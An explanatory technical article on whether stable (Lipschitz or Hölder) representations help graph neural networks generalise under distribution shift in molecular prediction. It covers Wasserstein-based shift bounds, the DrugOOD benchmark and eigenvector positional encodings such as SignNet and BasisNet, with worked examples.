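# Representation stability and out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks

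## What do stability and out-of-distribution generalisation mean?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes a prediction from that list. The representation is stable if a small change to the input changes the representation only a little. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well the network predicts on data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. According to one line of machine-learning theory, networks with stable representations lose less accuracy when the data change. Researchers have tested this idea most directly on molecules, using graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute on atoms and bonds much as an image network computes on pixels.

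In drug discovery, a chemist may have laboratory measurements for some compounds and want a model to predict which compounds in a much larger library will bind to a protein. Many compounds in the library have a different core structure from anything in the training data, or are much bigger. Suppose the chemist makes small edits to molecules, such as swapping an atom or deleting a bond, and measures how much the model's output changes. The question is whether that sensitivity helps predict how well the model will do on the unfamiliar compounds. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) built a benchmark for the underlying prediction problem from ChEMBL, a public database of such laboratory measurements, and found that accuracy fell substantially on unfamiliar molecules.

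### Stability and its constants

The usual way to make "only a little" exact is the Lipschitz constant. A function f is C-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − y‖,

where the double bars stand for distance. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest C that works. For f(x) = 3x it is 3: move the input by 0.1 and the output moves by 0.3, wherever the input started.

Some well-behaved functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. Take the square root near zero. Moving the input from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 0.1, ten times as far. Moving it from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output to 0.01, a hundred times as far, and the ratio keeps growing as the step shrinks. Still, the output change does go to zero along with the input change. Hölder stability captures this weaker property:

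‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^c, with c between 0 and 1.

The square root satisfies the Hölder condition with C = 1 and c = 1/2, and setting c = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines stability by the Hölder condition because the guarantee for its own method contains a square-root term.

A function can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be useless. For example, Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that a function returning the same answer for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

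Stability measures also differ in which inputs they cover. The worst-case constant covers every possible input, including ones that no dataset will ever contain. Khromov and Singh contrast it with a local constant, which they call "effective" and which takes the maximum only over the region where the data lie and its near surroundings. An average measure is less strict still. It takes the mean ratio of output change to input change when real inputs are perturbed slightly, so it can hide a few very large ratios. If 99 inputs have a ratio of 1 and one input has a ratio of 101, the average is 2 and the maximum is 101.

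In practice Khromov and Singh work with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Its norm at a point is the largest ratio that any tiny perturbation there can produce; a random edit usually gives less, because it seldom points in the most sensitive direction. The largest Jacobian norm over the training set is a floor under the local constant. So the quantities line up in a fixed order:

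average over training points ≤ largest value at a training point ≤ local constant ≤ worst-case constant ≤ computed upper bound.

This is a limitation for studying distribution shift, because the new data will lie outside the region around the training data. Khromov and Singh checked the lower bound on out-of-distribution samples for MNIST1D, a small artificial digit dataset, and it rose only marginally. That is mildly reassuring, but one toy dataset is little evidence about molecules.

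### Why computed bounds run so high

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no efficient general method is known. People compute an upper bound instead. The simplest bound uses a rule set out in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which states that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound for the network. For twenty layers that can each double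 a distance, this bound is 2^20, or about a million.

The product bound equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most. Real layers rarely align this way, and sometimes they cancel each other. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so the second ReLU's input is never positive. Therefore z is always 0, and so is the true constant.

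They also show that the product depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some large number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the product bound arbitrarily large. In the published cases they collect, the bound is loose by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10^20.

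The size of the error depends heavily on depth. Khromov and Singh trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a two-dimensional square, where they could closely estimate the true value by sampling a million inputs. The lower bound from the training points was 135.8, the estimate from the dense sample was 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The lower bound was nearly right because the output changes fastest near the boundary between classes, and some training points lie close to it. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, the lower bound and the product bound differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

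Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are worse still. Luo and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information across a sequence, has no finite worst-case constant because its sensitivity can grow with the size of the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modifies the architecture so that a bound exists. The modified model with competitive accuracy had a bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, against 148,480 for the ordinary baseline. Such a small value suggests that the network was operating far from its worst case, although activation size is not the same as sensitivity.

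The product bound can still be useful in training. Kuang and colleagues used it directly to train networks with sine and cosine activations, and these networks beat more elaborate methods on most of their classification tests. But for an ordinary trained network, a huge computed bound gives almost no information about how the network responds to real inputs.

### Source, target and the shift between them

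The source distribution is the one the training data come from. If the test data come from a different distribution, that one is called the target distribution. In-distribution (ID) error is the average error on new data from the source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) error is the average error on data from the target. The shift gap is OOD error minus ID error, or ID score minus OOD score when higher scores are better.

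*DrugOOD* separates source from target by grouping molecules by scaffold (a molecule's core of rings and the links between them), number of atoms, or assay (the laboratory experiment that produced the measurement). Ji and colleagues sort the groups, assign one stretch of the list to training, and reserve later stretches for OOD validation and testing. The ID test set is a random sample from the training groups. One of their scaffold datasets has 95,236 molecules across 34,807 scaffolds, an average of fewer than three molecules per scaffold.

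A molecule with a new scaffold can still resemble molecules in the training set. *Monroe* (2026), a paper on a model for molecular prediction, reports, for another collection of datasets, how similar each test molecule is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The scale runs from 0 for no shared substructures to 1 for identical ones. The mean similarity was 0.532 when molecules were assigned to the test set at random and 0.443 when molecules sharing a scaffold were kept together. About two thirds of the molecules in those datasets had a scaffold that no other molecule shared, so grouping by scaffold changed less than one might expect.

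The shift gap and OOD error are easy to confuse, but they can rank models in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues tested several graph networks on *DrugOOD*'s scaffold split and scored them by AUC, the chance (here in per cent) that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. A plain network scored 87.95 in distribution and 68.00 out of distribution, a gap of about 20 points. A network with an added component called BasisNet scored 78.44 and 66.32, a gap of about 12. BasisNet's smaller gap, which could be mistaken for much greater robustness, came from its lower score on familiar scaffolds. Its score on new scaffolds was no better than the plain network's.

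There are also different kinds of shift, and *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph models, gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the model may be tested on different molecules, but each molecule's correct label does not change. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same molecule can have a different correct label.

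Real data do not divide neatly into covariate shift and concept shift. Gui and colleagues class *DrugOOD* as covariate shift throughout, while Huang and colleagues treat its assay split as concept shift. The second reading seems better for assays, since different assays can test different proteins, and a compound that binds to one may not bind to another. *GOOD* acknowledges that building a concept shift unavoidably changes the inputs as well. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that *GOOD*'s shifts can be built properly only with synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones.

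Theorists often measure the size of a shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are only two molecules, A and B, at distance 10 from each other. The source is 80% A and 20% B, and the target is 30% A and 70% B. Half of the probability must move from A to B, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If A and B were at distance 1, the same change in proportions would give 0.5. The Wasserstein distance and the Lipschitz constant both depend on distances between inputs, which is why the theoretical bounds on the shift gap multiply the two.

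### Molecules as graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecular graph, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, with labels for properties such as the chemical element. Many models leave out the hydrogens, so ethanol becomes a chain of three nodes: carbon, carbon, oxygen. The nodes have no natural order, so a model's prediction should not depend on how they are numbered.

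Most GNNs work by message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing its atom. In each round it combines its own list with those of its neighbours, so after three rounds its list depends on everything up to three bonds away. The network then pools the lists, often by adding them up, and predicts from the result. This procedure cannot distinguish some graphs. If all nodes start out identical, a ring of six and two separate rings of three give the same result, because every node in both has two identical neighbours. A model's expressive power is the range of inputs it can distinguish and functions it can represent.

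The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records a graph's connections. In the normalised version that Huang and colleagues use, the diagonal entries are 1, each bonded pair of atoms gets the entry −1/√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are their numbers of neighbours, and all other entries are 0. Both bonds in ethanol get −1/√2, about −0.71. For two graphs with the same number of nodes, they measure distance as the difference between the Laplacians under the best matching of nodes.

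Positional encodings are extra features that mark where each node lies in its graph, and many methods take them from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. An eigenvector assigns one number to each node, and multiplying these numbers by the Laplacian only rescales them, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Ethanol's Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, and the eigenvector for 1 is (0.71, 0, −0.71), which separates the two ends of the chain from the middle and from each other. But flipping every sign gives an equally valid eigenvector, and when two eigenvalues are close, a slight edit to the graph can produce quite different eigenvectors. Even a stable encoding does not guarantee a stable prediction, because the network that receives it can magnify small differences.

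### Three claims to keep apart

"Stability helps under distribution shift" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

It can mean an upper bound on the shift gap, calculated from the model's stability constant and the Wasserstein distance between source and target. Such a bound can be proved under stated assumptions and still be too loose to be useful. The product bound that Khromov and Singh computed for ResNet50 was already around 10^27 before training began, which is too large to rule anything out. Even a tight bound on the gap does not guarantee low OOD error, since a model can perform equally badly on both distributions.

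It can also be a causal claim that making a model more stable, while changing nothing else, will lower its OOD error. Only an intervention can establish this. Comparing two architectures is not enough, because they usually differ in more than their stability. The bound is not enough either, because lowering an upper bound need not change a quantity that is far below it. Added stability may also reduce accuracy on the source distribution. When Newhouse and colleagues held a transformer's Lipschitz bound below 10, its accuracy on internet text was 21.2%, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. OOD error rises if ID error increases by more than the gap shrinks.

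The remaining meaning is that when several trained models are ranked by stability, the more stable ones have lower OOD error. This could be true even if stability has no causal effect on OOD error, for example if a better training recipe improves both. The ranking also depends on how stability is measured. Under the product bound, the rescaling described above can put two networks that compute the same function at opposite ends of the ranking.

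Ranking models by stability should be compared with simply picking the model with the best validation score. How well that simpler method works depends on the validation data. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that in a standard scaffold split the validation molecules also have scaffolds absent from the training set, so the validation score is itself an OOD measurement and can still rank models for the test set. The paper removes this advantage by keeping the test scaffolds separate and randomly redividing the remaining molecules between training and validation. A stability measure would be most useful in this harder setting, which a chemist faces when only familiar compounds are available for validation.

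## Why should a stable model do better under distribution shift?

The theoretical case for stability rests on one short proof. If a model's predictions and the correct answers both change slowly as the input changes, then the model's error must also change slowly. A model with small errors on the source molecules therefore can't have very large errors on nearby target molecules.

### The proof

The model h and the true function f, which gives the correct answer for every input, both return a single number, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The model's error on an input x is e(x) = |h(x) − f(x)|. The Lipschitz constants of h and f are C_h and C_f.

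Now go from a source input x to a target input y. The prediction changes by at most C_h · ‖x − y‖ and the correct answer by at most C_f · ‖x − y‖. At worst the two move in opposite directions, and the error grows by the sum:

e(y) − e(x) ≤ (C_h + C_f) · ‖x − y‖.

The next step is to pair up the two distributions. A transport plan moves probability from the source to the target, so it matches every bit of source probability with a bit of target probability. Average the inequality over the matched pairs. The starting points follow the source distribution and the end points follow the target distribution, so the left side becomes OOD error minus ID error. The right side becomes (C_h + C_f) times the average distance moved. This is true for every plan, including the one with the least average distance, and that least distance is the Wasserstein distance W. So

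OOD error ≤ ID error + (C_h + C_f) · W.

In the previous section's example, molecules A and B were at distance 10, the source was 80% A and 20% B, the target was 30% A and 70% B, and W was 5. Suppose the correct answers are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the model predicts 0.4 and 0.2. The true function has constant 0.03 and the model has constant 0.02, so the gap between OOD and ID error is at most 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The model's errors are 0.1 on A and 0.6 on B, so its ID error is 0.20, its OOD error is 0.45, and the gap equals the bound of 0.25.

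If the model instead predicts 0.6 for B rather than 0.2, its Lipschitz constant is still 0.02, so the bound is still 0.25. But the prediction now rises along with the correct answer, so the error on B is only 0.2 and the gap shrinks to 0.05. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast predictions change, not whether they change in the right direction.

This is still the best bound that W and the Lipschitz constants alone can give. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W is the most that the average value of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ between the two distributions. Some model and true function with the given constants therefore come arbitrarily close to the bound. A smaller bound requires more information about the model than its Lipschitz constant.

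The proof requires the two constants to hold only for the pairs that the plan matches, so a worst-case constant over all possible inputs is stronger than necessary.

### A perfectly stable model can be useless

Suppose the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the target is uniform on the interval from 0.1 to 1.1, and the correct answer is 2x. The target is the source shifted right by 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance W is 0.1. The constant predictor 0 is perfectly stable, but its error at x is 2x, which averages 1 on the source (ID) and 1.2 on the target (OOD). The predictor 2x has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and makes no errors on either distribution.

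Both predictors have the form ax, with different slopes a. The error at x is |2 − a| · x. The average x is 0.5 in the source and 0.6 in the target, and the bound on the gap is (a + 2) × 0.1.

| Slope a (the Lipschitz constant) | ID error | OOD error | Shift gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
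| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The bound holds in every row. But reducing the slope from 2 to 0 makes the model more stable and lowers the bound, while the ID error, the OOD error and the gap between them all rise. The bound is exact for the useless predictor (slope 0) and loosest, relative to the actual gap, for the perfect one (slope 2). The predictors with slopes 0 and 4 have identical errors on both distributions, but their bounds differ by a factor of three.

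Above slope 2, less stable predictors have larger gaps and larger errors, as an advocate of stability would expect. In this family, increasing stability helps until the model is as smooth as the true function, and increasing it further hurts.

### Where the bound came from

The general argument predates the interest in stability. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies classifiers such as a spam filter that is trained on one group of users and then used for another. In its first bound, which contains no Lipschitz constant, OOD error is at most ID error, plus a measure of how far apart the two input distributions are, plus the average difference between the two labelling rules.

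Their first measure of distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It doesn't depend on how near the inputs are to each other. In a scaffold split, the set of molecules with training scaffolds has probability 1 under the source and 0 under the target, so the measure takes its maximum value of 2 even if every test molecule is nearly a copy of some training molecule. A classifier's error rate can't exceed 1, so the resulting bound on target error is uninformative.

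Ben-David and colleagues considered this measure too strict and replaced it with one that depends on the class of models under consideration. The new one measures how much more often two models from the class can disagree on one distribution than on the other. It is smaller for simple classes, and one can estimate it from unlabelled data. It may not help much for a flexible neural network on a scaffold split, because the class could well contain two models that agree on all the training scaffolds and disagree on the new ones.

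The second bound also adds a term, λ, the joint error, which is the smallest sum of ID and OOD error that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class has low error on both distributions, so low ID error is no reason to expect low OOD error.

The Wasserstein distance W again took account of the distances between inputs. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) proved that OOD error is at most the sum of ID error, W, λ and a term for estimating W from samples. Their models come from a kernel space, where one inner product determines both the distances between inputs and the size of a function. They scale the loss so that its size in this space is at most 1. This limits how fast the error can change with the input, so the bound needs no explicit stability constant.

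Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, made the constant explicit. They assume that every model in the class has Lipschitz constant at most K, and they prove that

OOD error ≤ ID error + 2K · W + λ.

The 2K comes from comparing two models, each with Lipschitz constant K. Let g be the model that achieves the joint error λ. The OOD error of h is at most g's OOD error plus the average disagreement between h and g on the target. This disagreement is 2K-Lipschitz, so by the argument above its average is at most 2K · W higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the ID error of h plus the ID error of g. Since g's ID and OOD errors sum to λ, the OOD error of h is at most its ID error plus 2K · W + λ.

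In this version the true function may be as jagged as it likes, and λ is the price. The price depends on K, because a class of very smooth models may contain nothing that fits a less smooth truth. The example with the truth 2x shows how the two terms trade off. (Shen and colleagues restrict predictions to lie between 0 and 1, but the proof works for any numbers.) Among functions with constant at most K, for K below 2, the best joint model is a line of slope K that crosses the truth at x = 0.55, and its joint error is 0.505 × (2 − K). The amount added to the ID error is then:

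- K = 0: 0 + 1.01 = 1.01
- K = 1: 0.2 + 0.505 = 0.705
- K = 2: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4
- K = 3: 0.6 + 0 = 0.6

The guarantee is strongest when the hypothesis class is exactly as smooth as the true labelling function. Requiring more stability than that weakens even the guarantee, because λ rises faster than 2K · W falls.

Shen and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that linear layers and common activation functions are all Lipschitz, and that K "will not be too large" because developers regularise the weights. They are right that the layers and activation functions in the networks they used are Lipschitz. Their claim about the size of K is doubtful for deep networks if K is a computed bound, although the true constant may be much smaller.

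In their experiments, they train a network so that the Wasserstein distance W between its representations of source and target inputs is small, which requires unlabelled target data. On twelve transfers between categories of Amazon reviews, average accuracy rose from 77.84% for a network trained on the source alone to 82.43%. The method includes a penalty that pushes a network towards a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the penalty applies only to an auxiliary network that estimates the distance, and they switch it off when they update the features. The gain is therefore evidence that shrinking W helps, but the experiments don't test whether a more stable classifier does better.

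Shrinking W in representation space also doesn't necessarily help. Dividing every feature by 10 reduces W tenfold, but the layers that read the features must become ten times as sensitive to give the same predictions, so the product of W and sensitivity is unchanged. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a less artificial example, using a simple graph network on Cora, a dataset of papers linked by citations. As the encoder became deeper, the distance between two groups of encoded nodes fell from 0.182 to 0.055. The minimum classifier constant needed to keep the groups apart by a margin of 1 therefore rose from 5.5 to 18, and the measured constant rose too.

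### What Courty and colleagues proved

Huang and colleagues cite two papers for the idea that a model's Lipschitz constant limits its shift gap. The theorem in the paper by Shen and colleagues has that form, but the one in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) is rather different.

Courty and colleagues apply their smoothness condition to a reference function, the smooth function with the lowest joint error, rather than to the trained model. They allow the condition to fail for some matched pairs of source and target inputs. A pair fails when its reference values differ by more than r times the distance between the inputs, where r is a chosen rate. Rare failures increase the bound only a little. A larger r makes failures rarer but increases how much each unit of distance adds to the bound.

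Their Wasserstein distance also differs. It compares source inputs and their correct labels with target inputs and the model's predictions, so it is small when the model gives a target molecule roughly the label of the source molecule it is matched with. The resulting bound limits OOD error directly, with the joint error of the reference function as an extra term. The bound supports training a model to make such matches, but not the claim that a smaller Lipschitz constant in the trained model means a smaller gap, since that constant isn't in the bound.

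Still, allowing some failures improves on the plain Lipschitz condition. If 1% of matched pairs have very different answers, the plain constant can be enormous, while the version by Courty and colleagues adds a penalty proportional to that 1%.

### The Hölder version for graphs

Huang and colleagues needed a further extension, because of the square root in the stability guarantee for their positional encoding, SPE. Let D be the distance between two graphs, measured on their Laplacians as before. If a GNN with a finite Lipschitz constant takes both the graph and its encoding as input, their predictions for the two graphs differ by at most

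C₁ · D + C₂ · √D,

where C₁ and C₂ combine the constants of the GNN and the encoding.

From here the proof runs as before. They suppose that the true function satisfies the same inequality with the same C₁ and C₂, so the error changes by at most 2C₁ · D + 2C₂ · √D between two graphs. Averaging over a transport plan gives 2C₁ times the average of D, plus 2C₂ times the average of √D. The average of D under the best plan is W. The average of √D isn't a Wasserstein distance of the kind they started with, and this is where they use Jensen's inequality. For a function that bends downwards, like the square root, the average of the function's values is at most the function of the average. So the average of √D is at most √W, and

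OOD error − ID error ≤ 2C₁ · W + 2C₂ · √W.

If half of the molecules don't move and the other half move by 1, the average of the square roots is 0.5 and the square root of the average is about 0.71, so Jensen's inequality is somewhat loose. If every molecule moves by 0.5, both values are about 0.71 and the inequality is exact.

The square root matters most for small shifts. With C₁ = C₂ = 1 and W = 0.01, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.2. Making the shift a hundred times smaller cuts the first term a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. The bound therefore shrinks slowly, but it still goes to zero with the shift, which is the important property.

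Two details limit how directly this applies to Huang and colleagues' own tests on *DrugOOD*. The proposition concerns the average absolute error of a numerical prediction, but they score the tests by AUC. Adding 0.3 to every prediction changes the absolute error but not the AUC, so a bound on one isn't a bound on the other. Also, their distance matches the nodes of two graphs one to one, which requires graphs of the same size, so the bound as written doesn't cover a shift from small molecules to large ones.

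Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, avoid the size restriction by turning each graph into a function on a square, which makes graphs of any size comparable. They decompose the difference between a model's outputs on two graphs into a term for the mismatch between the processes that generated the graphs and a sampling term for each graph, which shrinks as the graph grows. The stability of the positional encoding appears as an explicit constant. However, their theory is for dense graphs, and molecules are sparse because each atom has only a few bonds, however large the molecule.

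Zhu and colleagues also bound the change in the model's outputs rather than in its error. By that measure, the constant predictor 0 in the worked example is ideal because its output never changes. The average output of the predictor 2x changes by 0.2 between source and target, as it should, because the correct answers change by the same amount.

### The true function has to be smooth too

Huang and colleagues place no condition on the true function when they introduce it in the main text. In the second step of the appendix proof, however, they assume that it lies in the model's class and so has the same constants. They don't include this assumption in the statement of the proposition.

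This is a substantial assumption. Making the model more stable doesn't change the true function, so it can't drive the gap to zero. But with a single Lipschitz constant for both functions, C_h + C_f becomes 2C_h, and the bound shrinks to zero as C_h does. For the constant predictor 0, 2C_h · W is 0, but the actual gap is 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 2x doesn't belong to a class of constant functions and the assumption is therefore false. But someone who lowers the stability constant in an experiment and reads off the shrinking bound may violate the assumption without noticing.

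With the two constants kept separate, lowering C_h to zero still leaves C_f · W in the bound. The modeller cannot control this term because C_f is a property of the true function.

Other papers make the assumption more explicit. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Domain-Transformer* (2022) states that the joint error drops out of its bound if the labelling functions belong to the model class. It then concludes too quickly that minimising the Wasserstein distance is enough for successful adaptation. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) is more careful about the Wasserstein bound, adding that one must also minimise the source error and assume a small joint error. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), on recurrent networks, explicitly assumes that a shift of limited size changes the outputs by a limited amount, and sets the two limits equal.

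Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, apply the same argument to ordinary generalisation, where the two distributions are a finite sample and the population it came from. The constant in their bound adds the sensitivity of the trained network to that of the best possible predictor, both computed from a chosen layer onwards and each weighted by how steeply the loss can change. At the last layer, the network's constant is 1 because no further layers follow, but the best possible predictor's constant stays in the bound. If the network maps two molecules with different correct answers to nearby representations, the predictor's constant is large, and a stable representation has only moved the problem from one constant to the other.

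For yes-or-no properties, the assumption limits how large a shift the bound can usefully cover. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for active molecules and 0 for inactive ones, and the closest active and inactive molecules are a distance r apart. The true function rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, so C_f is at least 1/r and the bound on the gap is at least W/r. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound can be informative only if W is smaller than r. The distribution must therefore move less, on average, than the distance between the two most similar molecules with opposite labels, and activity cliffs make that distance very small.

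The bound also assumes that the true function is the same in both distributions. Under concept shift, it must include an extra term for the average change in the correct answers, much as in the first bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Making the model more stable does not reduce that term.

### Using the bound to choose a model

Someone who knows all the terms in the bound can use it to guarantee a maximum OOD error. Suppose the true function has constant 2, model P has an ID error of 0.05 and constant 4, and model Q has an ID error of 0.15 and constant 1. The OOD error is then at most 0.05 + 6W for P and 0.15 + 3W for Q. P has the lower bound only when W is below about 0.033. For example, the bounds for P and Q are 0.11 and 0.18 at W = 0.01, and 0.65 and 0.45 at W = 0.1.

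This gives a precise sense in which stability matters more when the shift is larger. A chemist who wants protection against the worst outcome that the constants permit could also reasonably use it to choose a model. However, it doesn't predict which model will do better. Model P may well have the lower OOD error at W = 0.1, because nothing makes new scaffolds especially likely to lie in the direction where its error grows fastest.

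In practice, these terms are hard to measure. C_f is a property of chemistry that nobody has measured. Estimating W requires at least a sample of target molecules, and the estimate is poor when the data vary in many directions. In the result that Yu and colleagues use, the distance between a sample of size n and its population shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where d is the effective number of dimensions. At d = 10, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as much data.

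The distances aren't small either. Without hydrogens, propane is a chain of three carbons and cyclopropane is a ring of three, and their distance in the normalised Laplacian is 0.82. If every molecule in a shift moved that far, the bound for a predicted probability would be below 1 only if C_h and C_f added up to less than about 1.2. A model whose prediction went from 0 to 1 between those two molecules would have a C_h of at least about 1.2, which reaches that limit even if C_f is zero. For an ordinary trained network, the bound is therefore likely to be higher than any error the model could make.

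## How can graph features be made stable without losing information?

A graph network can't be stable if its input features change abruptly whenever the graph changes slightly. Laplacian eigenvectors, which many positional encodings are built from, do change this way. But they also capture structure that message passing misses, such as the difference between a ring of six atoms and two rings of three, so leaving them out loses information. SignNet, BasisNet, PEG, SPE and PEARL are methods for keeping that information while removing some or all of the abrupt changes.

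### Why eigenvectors jump

Each eigenvector can be multiplied by −1, so eight eigenvectors have 2^8 = 256 equally valid sign patterns, and the software returns an arbitrary one. Repeated eigenvalues leave more freedom. A ring of six atoms, such as the carbon skeleton of benzene, has Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvectors for 0.5 span a plane, and any two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane are equally valid. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) found in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* that 64% of the molecules in ZINC, a dataset of small drug-like compounds, have at least one repeated eigenvalue.

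Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a different problem. The eigenvectors are then unique up to sign, but a slight change to the matrix can turn them a long way. Take a small number e and the matrices

A = [[1 + e, 0], [0, 1 − e]] and B = [[1, e], [e, 1]].

Every entry of A − B is e or −e, so the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is 2e. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 + e and 1 − e. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of B are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The two sets of eigenvectors differ by a 45-degree rotation, however small e is. With e = 0.001, the matrices are 0.002 apart and each eigenvector moves by 0.77, about 380 times as far.

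The Davis–Kahan theorem shows which parts of this picture are fragile. It concerns a block of eigenvectors with consecutive eigenvalues. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the block moves, after the best possible rotation within it, by at most

√8 · D / g,

where D is the Frobenius distance between the two matrices and g is the smaller of the eigengaps just below and just above the block. Gaps inside the block don't matter.

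For a single eigenvector of A, both D and g are 2e, so the limit is √8, or about 2.8. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the theorem doesn't restrict how far the eigenvector can turn. For both eigenvectors together, no eigenvalues lie outside the block, so g is infinite and the limit is zero. This fits, because both pairs span the same plane. Individual eigenvectors can be unstable even when the space they span doesn't change, and PEG and SPE both use this fact.

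Davis–Kahan gives only an upper limit on how far a perturbation moves the eigenvectors. In *Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) proved a lower limit for the worst case. For any matrix without repeated eigenvalues, some tiny perturbation moves the eigenvectors by at least 0.99 times the perturbation's size divided by the smallest eigengap, even after the best choice of signs. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian all lie between 0 and 2, so in a molecule with 30 atoms the smallest gap is at most 2/29, or 0.069. If the encoding uses all the eigenvectors, some perturbation therefore moves them at least 14 times as far as it moves the matrix.

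This result applies to molecules only with a qualification, because it concerns arbitrarily small perturbations, and a bond in an unweighted graph is either present or absent. Only finitely many such graphs exist for a given number of atoms, so any encoding that depends on the graph alone satisfies a Lipschitz condition with some constant. The size of that constant matters in practice, and it could be enormous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unstable encodings had worked well in earlier experiments, which they attribute to training sets with at least a thousand small graphs. Molecular datasets are usually of that kind, so instability may matter less for them than the theory suggests.

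### SignNet and BasisNet: invariant but unstable

Earlier methods flipped signs at random during training so that the network would learn to ignore them. SignNet, by Lim and colleagues, builds this invariance into the architecture. It applies a network φ to both versions of each eigenvector v and adds the results:

φ(v) + φ(−v).

Flipping the sign of v swaps the two terms in φ(v) + φ(−v) and leaves the sum unchanged. Another network, ρ, combines the sums for all the eigenvectors into an encoding for each node. The sum can represent every function h that gives the same output for v and −v, because setting φ = h/2 reproduces h.

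SignNet removes some apparent information. Ethanol's eigenvector (0.71, 0, −0.71) gives the two ends of the chain different numbers, but flipping the sign swaps them, so SignNet must give both ends the same encoding. This is correct because the ends of an unlabelled chain are interchangeable. The main network can still use the atom labels to distinguish carbon from oxygen.

SignNet doesn't handle repeated eigenvalues. For benzene's ring, the software may return different pairs of eigenvectors for 0.5, and SignNet can then produce different encodings of the same molecule. BasisNet, the companion method, fixes this. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit eigenvectors for one eigenvalue. Any other valid choice has the form VQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and

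(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ.

The matrix VVᵀ is therefore the same for every choice of basis. BasisNet feeds the matrix for each distinct eigenvalue into a network, with separate weights for eigenspaces of different dimensions. It then combines the outputs.

Now the same graph always gets the same encoding, but similar graphs may still get very different ones. When e = 0 in matrix A, the only eigenvalue is 1, and BasisNet sends one matrix to its network for two-dimensional spaces. When e = 0.001, it sends two matrices to its network for one-dimensional spaces, so a tiny change in the input changes which weights process it. Huang and colleagues call this a hard partition of the eigenvectors and identify it as the source of the instability.

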